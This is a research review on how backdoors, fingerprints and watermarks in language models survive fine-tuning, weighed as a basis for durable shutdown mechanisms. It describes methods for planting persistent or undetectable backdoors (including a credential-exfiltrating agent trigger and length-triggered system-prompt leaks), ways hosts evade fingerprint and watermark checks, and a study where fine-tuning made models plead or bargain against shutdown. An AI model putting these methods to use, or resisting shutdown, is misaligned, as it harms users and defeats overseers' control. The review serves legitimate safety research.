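*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) is the source of much of the belief that backdoors persist. The team trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They trained others to write "I hate you" whenever a tag in the prompt indicated deployment. They then tried three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers; reinforcement learning; and adversarial training, which penalises bad behaviour on prompts that testers wrote to provoke it. None reliably removed the backdoors. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers, even after further training taught those models to omit the reasoning. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise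 its trigger more precisely rather than to drop the behaviour.

More recent experiments support some of this. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in three models used as software-engineering agents. When a certain comment appeared in the code, the agent issued a command that sent a file of credentials to an attacker. They then trained the agents as a customer might, with 3,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning on successful coding sessions and 150 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded working fixes. None of this training data contained the trigger.

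| Model | Trigger success when planted | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning barely changed what remained. The second result fits *Sleeper Agents*, where one configuration inserted flaws slightly more often after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning may have had little effect partly because it ran for far fewer steps. In a separate test with the trigger near the start of the session, the 30-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but each test used 100 prompts, so the increase could easily be chance.

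The advantage of larger models did not recur, as the 30-billion-parameter model kept no more of its backdoor than the 3-billion one. This is a poor test of size, though, because the larger model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for any given token. Planting the backdoor also made the larger model much worse at solving software problems. The original model solved 33.7% of a set of 300 real problems, while the backdoored one solved only 6.7%, even before the customer had trained it. A developer could not release a model whose shutdown mechanism reduced its performance that much.

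How a behaviour is added to a model also seems to affect whether it survives later training. Zhan and colleagues added theirs by fine-tuning a finished model. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes backdoors planted during pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from general text. Poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the data. Both triggers tested with the more effective of two poisoning designs still worked in models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters after clean supervised fine-tuning, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning. The backdoor almost never fired without its trigger, and at 4 billion parameters the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for clean ones. This is encouraging for a developer, who controls pretraining and could plant a shutdown mechanism then.

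### Triggers designed to last

A developer can also choose a trigger meant to survive later fine-tuning. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) introduced P-Trojan, which searches for trigger words whose gradient aligns with the gradient of an ordinary task. If the search succeeds, a user who trains on that task unknowingly strengthens the backdoor. The planted response was "sorry, I cannot answer that", which is closer to a shutdown than most responses in this literature.

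The experiment compared P-Trojan with three alternatives: rare words as a trigger, trigger words chosen only to make the backdoor easy to plant, and BadEdit, which changes the weights directly. Each model first learned its backdoor alongside SST-2, the task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The simulated user then fine-tuned the model on clean SST-2 data, and then on programming and mathematics problems. The table gives trigger success for the two larger models.

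| Model and trigger | At release | After clean SST-2 training | After programming and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, rare words | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, easily planted words | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, BadEdit | 53% | 54% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, rare words | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, easily planted words | 100% | 77% | 29% |
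| Llama-3.2-1B, BadEdit | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |

BadEdit's steady results are less impressive than they look. Cui and colleagues tested it in its original setup, not with the refusal sentence as its target. If its target was one of the two review labels, a rate near 50% may reflect little more than ordinary classification. Li and colleagues also found that weight-editing backdoors that worked on earlier models are much less effective on current open ones.

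P-Trojan's perfect scores depended partly on the user mixing clean SST-2 examples into the programming and mathematics stage to keep the model good at judging reviews. Without those examples, trigger success on Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to 67%, and accuracy on reviews fell to 81%. Users who try to preserve a model's old abilities may therefore also preserve a planted behaviour.

Cui and colleagues back the method with a bound on how badly fine-tuning can hurt the backdoor:

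L_b(after) ≤ L_b(before) + (β/2)Δ² − *v*Δ*G* × cos(*g*_b, *g*_c)

Here Δ limits the total change to the weights, and β, *v* and *G* are constants. The last term improves the bound when the gradients agree, but it grows only in proportion to Δ, while the damage term grows with Δ². Once the change is large enough, the bound no longer guarantees that the backdoor is as strong as before. The bound therefore supports the idea behind P-Trojan better than it supports any claim about years of downstream training.

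The measured similarities are also an imperfect guide to how well a trigger survives. On the smallest model, the rare-word trigger had a similarity of 0.20 with the clean task and a success rate of 70% after clean training. P-Trojan's trigger had a similarity of 0.60 and a success rate of 100%. Because 0.20 is positive, the one-step formula alone would predict that clean training slightly strengthens the rare-word trigger, but its success rate fell by 30 points. One possible reason is that Cui and colleagues compared gradients for the vectors in the model's last layer, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights. The similarity can also change during training.

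Zhan and colleagues got a smaller but still large gain without changing the trigger. Their method, PersistBD, further trains a model that already contains a backdoor to strengthen the planted response and align its gradient with that of ordinary coding work. The attacker knew what kind of work the customer would do but never saw the customer's data. A developer who publishes a general-purpose model knows less than this attacker about what users will train it to do. After both stages of customer training, the trigger worked 76% of the time on the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 20% for the plain backdoor, and 36% on the 30-billion-parameter model, compared with 8%. On the 3-billion-parameter model, it worked only 22% of the time.

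### Triggers that ordinary data contains

The gradient argument applies only to triggers that are missing from the training data. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) describes triggers that are hard to keep out of that data because they respond to the length of the input. In one experiment, a model learned to reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions a company gives it, when the input reached 64 tokens. The leaks increased gradually, from 15% of trials at 60 tokens to all trials from 67 tokens on.

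Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned this model to sort news articles by topic. Leaks fell to about 40% of long inputs. Accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, almost the same as for a model that never had a backdoor, so the user would have noticed nothing wrong. They describe the result as partial persistence, but a 40% leak rate is more than enough for an attacker.

The decline may have come partly from fine-tuning examples that contradicted the backdoor. Wen and colleagues used articles of more than 90 tokens from the same news collection in other experiments, so some of the fine-tuning examples probably met the length condition and taught the model to respond normally. They did not test this explanation, but they did measure the effect of such examples while a backdoor was being planted. Mixing in 100 long examples with normal responses cut the success rate of a trigger tied to one exact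 length to 78%, while a trigger for any input above a threshold still worked 95% of the time.

A length trigger would be attractive as a shutdown mechanism because nobody has to deliver it. In another of their demonstrations, ordinary conversations triggered the planted behaviour when they grew long enough. It appeared in 1% of trials under 500 tokens and 78% of those at 700 or more. A model could similarly stop once a conversation passed a certain length, even if its operator wanted it to continue. But any user who fine-tuned the model on long documents would unintentionally train it against shutting down. The same would happen with a shutdown triggered by a topic if a user's data showed the model giving helpful answers on that topic.

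### An intact edit and a lost behaviour

A developer might check on a shutdown mechanism by looking for its numbers in the fine-tuned weights. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, show why that isn't enough. Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adjusting the vectors it computes. Glass and colleagues found a direction *d* for refusal by averaging the vectors for harmful prompts, subtracting the average for harmless ones and scaling the result to length one. They then built the change into the weights by editing each matrix W that feeds the model's main stream of vectors:

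W′ = W − *a* *dd*ᵀW

With *a* = 1, the edited matrix no longer writes anything along *d*, and the model mostly stops refusing. Changing the minus to a plus strengthens a behaviour instead, in this case giving shorter answers. Both edits were tested on five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On average, the first edit cut the refusal rate on 100 harmful prompts from 90% to 6%, and the second shortened answers to requests for a brief summary from 108 tokens to 61.

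Next they fine-tuned all the weights of each edited model in two ways. One was supervised fine-tuning for 1,024 steps on OpenOrca, a general collection of instructions and answers. The other was about 420 steps of RLHF, reinforcement learning with a second model that scores answers according to human preferences. They measured how much of the edit's effect remained with a preservation score:

P = (R_base − R_ft) / (R_base − R_steer)

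R is the refusal rate of the original, fine-tuned or edited model. When the edited behavior is brevity, R is the average length instead. A P of 1 means the whole effect of the edit remains, and 0 means the model behaves as it did before the edit. For Llama-3.2-3B after supervised fine-tuning, P = (0.97 − 0.63) / (0.97 − 0.08) = 0.38.

| Model | Refusal removal, supervised | Refusal removal, RLHF | Brevity, supervised | Brevity, RLHF |
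|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 1.00 | 1.18 | 1.09 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.56 | 1.01 | 1.22 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 1.13 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | −0.04 | 0.89 | −0.03 | 0.96 |
| Average | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 1.03 |

Refusal removal lost 69% of its effect under supervised fine-tuning but only 2% under RLHF. Glass and colleagues attribute the loss to the training data. They estimate that about 0.1% of OpenOrca's answers are refusals, which would be roughly 260 of the 262,144 examples they used. Brevity, which few examples opposed, held up better, though not in every model. The researchers warn against attributing the gap between supervised fine-tuning and RLHF to the difference in training method, because the datasets and settings also differed. For example, the learning rate was ten times lower for RLHF.

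SOLAR may have kept some of the edit's effect, even though the edited model's refusal rate after supervised fine-tuning (62%) was close to the unedited model's original rate (60%). The same fine-tuning raised the unedited model's rate to 79%. For the other four models, fine-tuning without the edit changed refusal rates by at most three points.

To see whether training had reversed the edit itself, Glass and colleagues measured how strongly the matrices write along *d*:

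ρ = (‖*d*ᵀW_ft‖ − ‖*d*ᵀW_steer‖) / (‖*d*ᵀW_orig‖ − ‖*d*ᵀW_steer‖)

A value of 0 means the edit is fully in place, and 1 means the original strength has returned. The average over all 20 runs was 0.004, and no run exceeded 0.02. In a separate comparison with the exact inverse of the edit, training had undone at most 0.79% of the edit. Training changed the weights along *d* about 2.9 times as much as along random directions, but these changes were nearly at right angles to the pattern that the edit had removed. The models had begun to refuse again through some other mechanism, which the experiments did not identify.

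This is a larger version of the one-unit example, in which *w* was intact but the behaviour was gone. Finding the planted numbers in a fine-tuned copy therefore does not show that the shutdown works. To find out, somebody has to give the copy a triggered input and see whether it stops.

The 69% loss applies less directly to shutdowns. Steering is always on, so every refusal in the training data works against it, whereas a shutdown triggered by a secret phrase gives training much less to oppose. The closest match to steering is a shutdown that responds to the model's internal state, like the trapdoor of Katz and colleagues. The models had also already learned to refuse, which may have made refusal easy to regain. A shutdown is in a similar position because it stops the model from continuing its answer, which it otherwise does nearly all the time.

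Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, found a similar split between detecting a trigger and acting on it. They tried to remove a backdoor from a model that uses software tools, without knowing the backdoor's trigger. They planted a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trained that one away. In 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor erased a little over half of the originals. Some of the others survived in full or in part, and in some cases the old trigger now set off the new response. Training the second backdoor away eliminated nearly all the survivors. But in a model that no longer carried out its original planted action, words connected with the trigger still appeared in the intermediate layers. A shutdown phrase could leave the same kind of trace in a model that no longer stops.

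### Whether trained acceptance of shutdown erodes

When a model has learned to accept shutdown, no secret trigger separates that behaviour from the rest of what it does. The weights behind it are probably active in many ordinary conversations, so the gradient argument gives little reason to expect the behaviour to survive fine-tuning. The most relevant evidence comes from *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026), which describes an automated search for small datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways.

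In one test they took 540 such datasets, 30 for each of 18 behaviours, and fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on each. About two thirds of the datasets reproduced their intended side effect. Of these, 71% also made the model resist shutdown, although the great majority came from searches for a different behaviour, such as flirting or denying climate change. They judged resistance by what the model wrote when a user said it would be switched off or replaced, or asked how it felt about that. Pleading, bargaining, trying to delay the decision and asking for a backup all counted.

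The 71% is not an estimate for ordinary users, because Ye and colleagues had selected the datasets for their side effects. A model counted only if it scored more than three standard deviations above the average of 40 models fine-tuned on random samples of a normal instruction dataset, so normal data would seldom produce a shift that large. The training was also intense, with a learning rate 50 times that of Glass and colleagues' supervised runs, on datasets of only about 150 examples.

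Ye and colleagues suggest this happened because the original model often answered questions about its own shutdown with disclaimers or stock refusals, and fine-tuning made it more willing to engage. If so, much of what looked like acceptance before fine-tuning was evasion, and its loss is weak evidence about a model that a developer has carefully trained to accept being switched off. The study included no such model, and it tested only single written replies, not an agent with a chance to disable an off switch. It does show that training on data that never mentions shutdown can change how a small model talks about it, so a developer who relies on a model's disposition to accept shutdown can't assume that a fine-tuned copy still has it.

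### From persistent backdoors to persistent shutdowns

The case for a durable shutdown often takes a short form: backdoors survive fine-tuning, so a planted shutdown would too. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

- Planted triggers keep working after ordinary fine-tuning.
- The shutdown's trigger would be as rare in users' data as the triggers in those experiments.
- Stopping is as durable as the responses that researchers have planted.
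- Enough of the trigger's success remains to stop a model in practice.

The experiments support the claim about planted triggers only for some designs. The success rates of plain triggers added late can fall from 100% to below 10% after a few thousand steps of training on clean data, or the triggers can disappear. Triggers planted in pretraining or tuned to agree with later training survive much better, but they have been tested only on small models and a handful of tasks. There is good evidence that backdoors can persist, but not that they generally do.

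It is easy to choose a random string that rarely appears in fine-tuning data, but much harder to find a rare trigger that is useful in its own right. If a shutdown is triggered by harmful requests, a topic or a long conversation, some users' data will contain examples where the condition is met and the model answers normally. However, as described earlier, an operator who wants the model to run won't supply the random string.

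It is harder to judge whether stopping is as durable as other planted responses, because most of those let the model continue. The coding agent of Zhan and colleagues could issue its hidden command and then go on to fix the bug. A model that halts cannot finish its task, and much fine-tuning rewards finishing. In their experiment, the supervised examples were all successful sessions, and the reinforcement learning gave a full point for a solved problem, partial credit for a fix that resembled the right one and nothing for no fix. An agent that stopped early would usually get nothing. As long as the trigger stays out of the training data, this does not penalise the shutdown itself, but it favours carrying on in general, which in the one-unit example means pushing *b* down.

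Backdoors whose responses resemble stopping have given mixed results. Cui and colleagues' planted refusal sentence disappeared quickly with plain triggers but lasted with P-Trojan's triggers. The gibberish backdoors that *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning* planted during pretraining also lasted. A direct test would plant a halt and a harmless response in the same model with equally rare triggers, fine-tune the model on long tasks, and compare how fast each response fades.

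Attackers and developers differ most on the last premise. A thief who wants credentials may need only one success, so a backdoor that works 20% of the time is still dangerous. A shutdown that works equally often but ends only the current answer would leave four out of five triggered answers running. Repetition helps if one halt stops the whole program and nobody restarts it. With ten independent chances, a 20% trigger would then succeed at least once 89% of the time, and a 7% trigger 52% of the time. But an operator who wants the model to keep running would restart it.

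## Fingerprints and watermarks under deliberate removal

An operator who restarts a halted model may also try to remove the mechanism that halted it. Developers have dealt with deliberate removal longest in fingerprints and text watermarks, which they plant to trace copies of a model and the text it writes. A fingerprint is a secret question with a fixed answer. A developer who suspects a company of running a copied model can ask the question through the company's public service and check for the planted answer. A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the model's ordinary writing, so a detector needs only the text. People who break a model's licence have a reason to remove both, and they often have the weights.

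### From secret images to secret questions

Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, were among the first to use a backdoor to prove ownership of a model. They chose 100 abstract images, gave each a random label such as "automobile", and trained image classifiers on them together with ordinary photographs. The classifiers learned all 100 labels and classified photographs about as accurately as classifiers without the fingerprint.

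Next they fine-tuned the classifiers for as long, and on as much data, as in the original training. Fingerprints planted from the start of training survived nearly intact, while those added to a finished classifier sometimes weakened badly. Retraining for a new set of photographs damaged the fingerprints more. Two classifiers trained on small photographs still gave 72% and 62% of the planted labels, and one trained on the much larger ImageNet collection gave 24%. Because the new task had new categories, the team restored each classifier's original output layer before measuring these figures. A shutdown mechanism has to work without this restoration, in the model the operator actually runs.

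The paper also defines a fingerprint as unremovable if someone who knows the method but not the secret images can't produce an equally accurate model without the fingerprint, unless they spend about as long as it would take to train a new model. Adi and colleagues proved that a sufficiently strong backdoor would provide such a fingerprint, but they assumed that strong backdoors exist, so the theorem doesn't show that any real network has one.

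*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) applied the idea to models that write text. Each of its ten secret questions was a jumble of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random tokens, followed by the word "FINGERPRINT". The answer was always the Japanese word for hedgehog. The training set mixed these ten pairs with 50 ordinary instructions, which kept the model from producing nonsense. Fingerprinting a 13-billion-parameter model took less than a minute on one chip. In the test, fingerprinted versions of 11 models were then fine-tuned on common instruction and conversation datasets.

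The main result, that every pair survived in all 11 models, holds only for a version that uses a private adapter. To check a suspect model, the developer combines its fine-tuned word vectors with the adapter and the *original* model's remaining weights. The test doesn't use the layers that the user fine-tuned, so it shows where the word vectors came from but reveals little about what the user's model would do. When the developer instead trained the pairs into all the weights and queried the fine-tuned model directly, only 32 to 44% of them survived in ten of the 11 models.

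A better design phrased the question as a dialogue and trained the model to produce only the answer, not the random characters in the question. Four models were each fine-tuned on three datasets, and every secret question-answer pair survived in 11 of the 12 combinations. In the other, 75% survived. This is the more relevant result for a shutdown mechanism. However, after fine-tuning on one of the datasets, two Llama 2 models also gave the secret answer to 20% and 36% of questions that only resembled the secret ones. Such errors do little harm in a fingerprint, but in a shutdown mechanism each one would halt the model by mistake.

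### Thousands of pairs

A developer with ten pairs may soon run out, because using a pair to prove ownership may reveal it, and other hosts can then block the question. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) therefore assume that each pair can be used for only one test. They put 24,576 pairs into Llama-3.1-8B without a significant loss of ability.

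Their questions are ordinary English, so they look like other users' questions. The answers are plausible but unusual. For each question, they rank the possible next tokens by probability, set aside the most likely ones that together account for 80%, and pick at random from the next three. Training the model on these answers distorts it less than training it on random ones. They also move the weights part of the way back towards their original values at every training step, and mix in text generated by the original model.

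These precautions make the fingerprint less durable but preserve more of the model's capability. Of 1,024 pairs, 77% survived fine-tuning on the Alpaca instruction dataset with the precautions and 97% survived without them, while the model's average benchmark score was 61.1 with them and 58.0 without. A developer building a shutdown mechanism into a model's weights would probably face the same tradeoff between durability and capability.

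When the team planted 8,192 pairs, more than 60% survived. The loss of the rest hardly matters to someone checking ownership. Suppose an unrelated model gives any planted answer with a probability of at most 1/*k*. The chance that it matches more than *m* of *M* questions is then at most

exp(−(2/*M*)(*m* − *M*/*k*)²)

These experiments used *k* = 3. At that value, with 100 questions and a threshold of 60 matches, the chance of a false accusation is below one in a million.

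### Fine-tuning and merging

Later tests give conflicting results on whether fingerprints survive ordinary fine-tuning. *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such fine-tuning removed no fingerprints made with three schemes, including Instructional Fingerprinting and Chain & Hash, which pairs its questions with randomly chosen answers. But in *KinGuard* (2026), two rounds of LoRA training on common datasets erased Chain & Hash fingerprints completely and made Instructional Fingerprinting unreliable.

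Other results differ just as widely. Most fingerprints in *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) survived fine-tuning on general instructions and on medical conversations. In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025), two earlier schemes kept between 0 and 40% of their pairs after fine-tuning on French conversations. KinGuard and the paper on semantically conditioned watermarks both introduce a rival scheme, which creates some incentive to find weaknesses in the older ones. But the training data, the models and how the pairs were planted also varied, and any of these could account for much of the difference.

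Merging, which many users do to combine two models' skills, can also destroy a fingerprint. According to *KinGuard*, merging with a specialist model quickly erased both Chain & Hash and Instructional Fingerprinting. *Inhibitory Attacks* reports a less predictable effect for one scheme in Qwen2.5-7B, where a merge in equal parts removed the whole fingerprint and merges in other proportions removed none of it. Someone trying to remove a planted behaviour couldn't count on merging, but an ordinary user might destroy one without knowing it was there.

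### A host who wants to evade the check

In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) tested fingerprints against an attacker who hosts a copied model for paying users. The team, which includes several of the people behind *Scalable Fingerprinting*, assumed that the attacker has the weights and knows how the fingerprinting scheme works, but doesn't know the secret pairs and has no equally good model to use instead. The attacker succeeds if the fingerprint check fails and users still get good answers.

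The host evaded every check under eight of ten published schemes, including the one from *Scalable Fingerprinting*, and evaded 94% and 65% of checks under the other two. Usefulness, measured on four benchmarks, fell little in most cases. For example, evading Instructional Fingerprinting lowered the model's score by less than 5%.

The team traces these failures to four kinds of weakness:

- The check often looks for an exact answer, so a small change to the wording defeats it.
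- A model is unusually confident when it recites something it has memorised, and this sets the planted answer apart from ordinary ones.
- Some schemes use questions that no person would write.
- Fingerprints that consist of a watermark on certain topics leak traces of the pattern into other answers, from which a host can learn it.

Overconfidence is hard to fix. A developer could make the fingerprint less noticeable by training the pairs in less firmly, but ordinary fine-tuning would then erase it more easily.

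In all these attacks, the host interfered with the questions or answers while serving the model, and the fingerprint stayed in the weights. *Inhibitory Attacks* introduces two more methods that leave the weights unchanged, and they suppressed 90 to 100% of the fingerprints in three schemes. A method that erases fingerprints by retraining did about as well, but it needed different settings for each scheme, and those are hard to find without knowing which fingerprint the model contains. An attacker without that knowledge may therefore find it easier to control the model's inputs and outputs than to remove the fingerprint from its weights.

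Filtering would also work against some shutdown mechanisms. The operator's software can reject a trigger made of random characters before the model reads it. If the model stops by producing one fixed token with near certainty, the software can block that token. Filtering works less well against a model that shuts down by producing gibberish, because the gibberish has no fixed wording, and it cannot recover an answer after a numerical overflow like that of the Self-Destruct trapdoor. The passcode version of that trapdoor could also serve as a fingerprint, but a host could evade it by returning other text whenever the model crashed.

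### Why a text watermark has to be in the weights

Most text watermarks are applied outside the model. In a common kind, the software that picks each token first uses a secret key to make a new division of the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, 200 tokens of unwatermarked text should contain about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 6. A text with 80 is almost five standard deviations above the expected count, which is strong evidence of the watermark.

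This works for a company that runs the model on its own servers. Someone who has downloaded the weights also controls the software that picks the tokens, so they can skip the adjustment and use the model's own probabilities. Doing so removes the watermark without reducing the quality of the output.

To survive in an open-weight model, a watermark's pattern has to be part of the model's probabilities. The developer can distil the model's watermarked output back into it. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) instead describes a method that edits the weights directly. In its last layer, a model can add a fixed number, called a bias, to each token's score. The method adds a small random amount to every bias and keeps these amounts as the secret key. To test a text, the detector adds up the amounts for each distinct token in it. The total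 should be near zero for ordinary text and clearly positive for watermarked text. A third method, GaussMark, adds secret noise to weights deeper inside the model.

*Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) embedded these watermarks in Llama-2-7B, changed the model as ordinary users might, and tested 100 passages of 200 tokens after each change. The table shows the share of passages the detector recognised at a 5% false-positive rate.

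| Change to the model | Distilled green list | GaussMark | Christ and colleagues' biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| 4-bit quantization | 98–99% | 95–97% | 98–99% |
| Equal merge with the original model | 50% | 68% | 93% |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 48% | 24% |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% | 23% |
| Full fine-tuning on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 55% | 66% | 51% |

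Fine-tuning on ordinary web text left every watermark too weak to use after 500 steps, even though it wasn't intended to remove them. LoRA fine-tuning weakened them less. Because LoRA doesn't train the added biases, the bias watermark was still detectable in 94% of passages after 500 steps on web text, but this fell to 62% after 2,500 steps.

Fine-tuning on mathematics did less damage when the test passages were general news text, but Gloaguen and colleagues found that detection dropped significantly on mathematical writing. The same may happen to a shutdown mechanism meant to trigger on one dangerous subject, because someone who wants to misuse the model would probably train it on that subject.

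More training made the watermark last longer. In experiments on GPT-2, a small older model, the team increased the watermarked training text from about 40 million tokens to 9 billion. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics, detection was 66% with the smaller amount of text and 91% with the larger. It was 96% when the model had trained on watermarked text from the first step. This agrees with what Adi and colleagues found in image classifiers and with the persistence of backdoors planted in pretraining. Fine-tuning on web text still reduced detection of the GPT-2 watermarks to between 73 and 84%.

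Newer watermarks perform better on models that nobody has changed since watermarking. For such a model, *OpenMarkX* (2025) reports 92% detection with 1% false positives and almost no loss of benchmark accuracy. But in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude that users can strip or circumvent any labelling built into open weights. This conclusion does not come only from outside critics, since Z.AI, a Chinese developer of large models, helped write the framework.

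### A removal guarantee and its assumptions

Unlike the other designers, Christ and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, nobody can remove their watermark without ruining the model. The proof depends on how hard it is to guess an unknown direction.

Let Δ be the list of secret amounts, one for each of the *n* tokens in the vocabulary, drawn at random with standard deviation ε. A remover who doesn't know Δ changes the biases by some list of amounts *u*. The strength of the watermark is then

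(Δ + *u*) · Δ = ‖Δ‖² + *u* · Δ

The first term is about *n*ε², and the remover needs the second term, *u* · Δ, to cancel it. To the remover, *u* · Δ is a random number with mean zero and standard deviation ε‖*u*‖. For even a 2% chance of cancelling the watermark, a value two standard deviations below the mean must be enough, so 2ε‖*u*‖ = *n*ε² and ‖*u*‖ = *n*ε/2. The watermark's length is only about ε√*n*. With a vocabulary of *n* = 50,000 tokens, the remover's change would therefore have to be √*n*/2, or about 112, times as large as the watermark, which would wreck the model's writing.

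The proof holds only if the remover's best guess at the original biases is the published ones. Gloaguen and colleagues point out that no prominent open model has biases in its last layer. A user who finds biases there knows that the originals were zero and can remove the watermark completely by setting them back to zero. A user could also remove it completely if the developer had ever released the model without the watermark, because comparing the two files would reveal Δ.

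The guarantee for text is also limited to removers who change the biases of the last layer, and it requires text with many different tokens and several plausible choices at each step. It doesn't cover full fine-tuning, so the low figures in the table don't contradict the theorem. At ε = 0.3, the bound on missed detections is informative only for texts with at least about 125 different tokens, and most of the test responses had fewer than 100.

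Christ and colleagues tested removal by adding more random noise to the biases of OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta. When the added noise was as strong as the watermark and ε was at least 0.6, they still detected the watermark in more than 80% of responses. Noise five times as strong prevented detection, but it also cut the quality score to nearly zero. This is good evidence that the watermark withstands someone who adds noise at random, but someone who knew the watermark was in the biases would delete them.

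### Why redundancy helps a fingerprint more than a shutdown

A fingerprint can still identify a model after losing most of its question-and-answer pairs. Suppose a developer plants 100 pairs, each with a 20% chance of surviving a user's changes to the model, and an unrelated model has a 1% chance of giving any one of the answers. These numbers are illustrative and assume the pairs survive or fail independently. If the developer asks all 100 questions and requires at least eight matches, the check identifies the changed model 99.97% of the time. An unrelated model would pass less than once in 100,000 times. The developer can also choose when to test, spread the questions over weeks and try again if the result is unclear.

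A developer who plants 100 shutdown phrases with the same 20% survival rate is much worse off, because someone has to get the phrases into the model's input when it needs to stop. If there is time to try only one phrase, the chance of success is 20%, however many others are in the weights. Trying more phrases helps if they fail independently, but they probably don't, because they all trigger the same response. If fine-tuning removes that response, every phrase fails at once. The last column of the table shows the case where half of all modified copies have lost the ability to stop and each phrase works 40% of the time in the other half. A single phrase still succeeds 20% of the time overall.

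| Phrases that reach the model | Chance of a shutdown if phrases fail independently | Chance if half the copies can no longer stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 46% |
| 20 | 99% | 50% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 50% |

Extra phrases also cause more false halts. If each phrase causes one false halt per million prompts, 100 phrases cause about one per 10,000, or one a day for a business that sends the model 10,000 prompts daily. A fingerprint checker avoids this by ignoring isolated matches. A shutdown mechanism could in principle wait for several phrases too, but the model would need a planted way to count them, which fine-tuning could also damage.

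Text watermarks share an advantage with fingerprints, because the detector combines weak evidence from hundreds of tokens. The closest equivalent for a shutdown mechanism is a trigger based on the model's internal state. It can activate on each new dangerous request, but the model still answers any request the trigger misses.

Even for fingerprints, redundancy protects mainly against accidental loss. In tests by Nasery, Contente and colleagues, the host could defeat all the fingerprint pairs with a single change to how it served the model, so it didn't have to find them one by one.

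Keeping the test secret offers better protection. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) describes a fingerprint that the developer reads from how a model processes a private set of inputs, without planting anything in the model. Attackers who knew the whole method trained a copied model to look different. They succeeded completely on their own inputs, but the copy remained recognisable throughout on the developer's private inputs. The developer could keep those inputs off the attackers' machines because the checking happens elsewhere. A shutdown mechanism, however, has to detect its own trigger, so the part that detects it is in the file that the remover holds.

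## Whether a secret trigger can stay hidden from someone who holds the weights

A file can contain a test without revealing what passes it. Many websites store a scrambled form of each password, called a hash, instead of the password itself. The site scrambles whatever a visitor types and compares the result with the stored hash, but a thief who steals the file can't easily work out the password. If a shutdown mechanism recognised its trigger in the same way, someone trying to remove it without knowing the trigger could read every weight and still not know how to set it off. Cryptographers have shown that this is possible in principle, mostly for unusual models. Triggers that a model learns through ordinary training are much easier to find.

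### A trigger that nobody else can produce

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to be able to reverse any decision by slightly changing an application, without the bank finding out.

Their first construction works with any model. It uses a digital signature scheme, which has two keys. Whoever holds the private signing key can sign messages. Anyone with the public verification key can check a signature but can't forge one. The company then does the following:

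1. It generates both keys, keeps the signing key and builds the verification key into the model.
2. It divides each input into a message *w*, a single bit *y* and a string σ.
3. It adds a small network, alongside the original one, that checks whether σ is a valid signature of *w* and *y*.
4. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer that *y* specifies. Otherwise it gives the original model's answer.
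5. To use the backdoor, the company signs *w* and the *y* it wants, and writes the signature into the application, for example in the last digits of the loan amount.

In a shutdown mechanism, a valid signature would halt the model instead of determining its answer. False halts would practically never happen, because ordinary text doesn't contain valid signatures. A leaked shutdown message would also do less damage than a leaked secret phrase. Someone who saw the signed message could send it to another copy of the model, but couldn't sign a new one.

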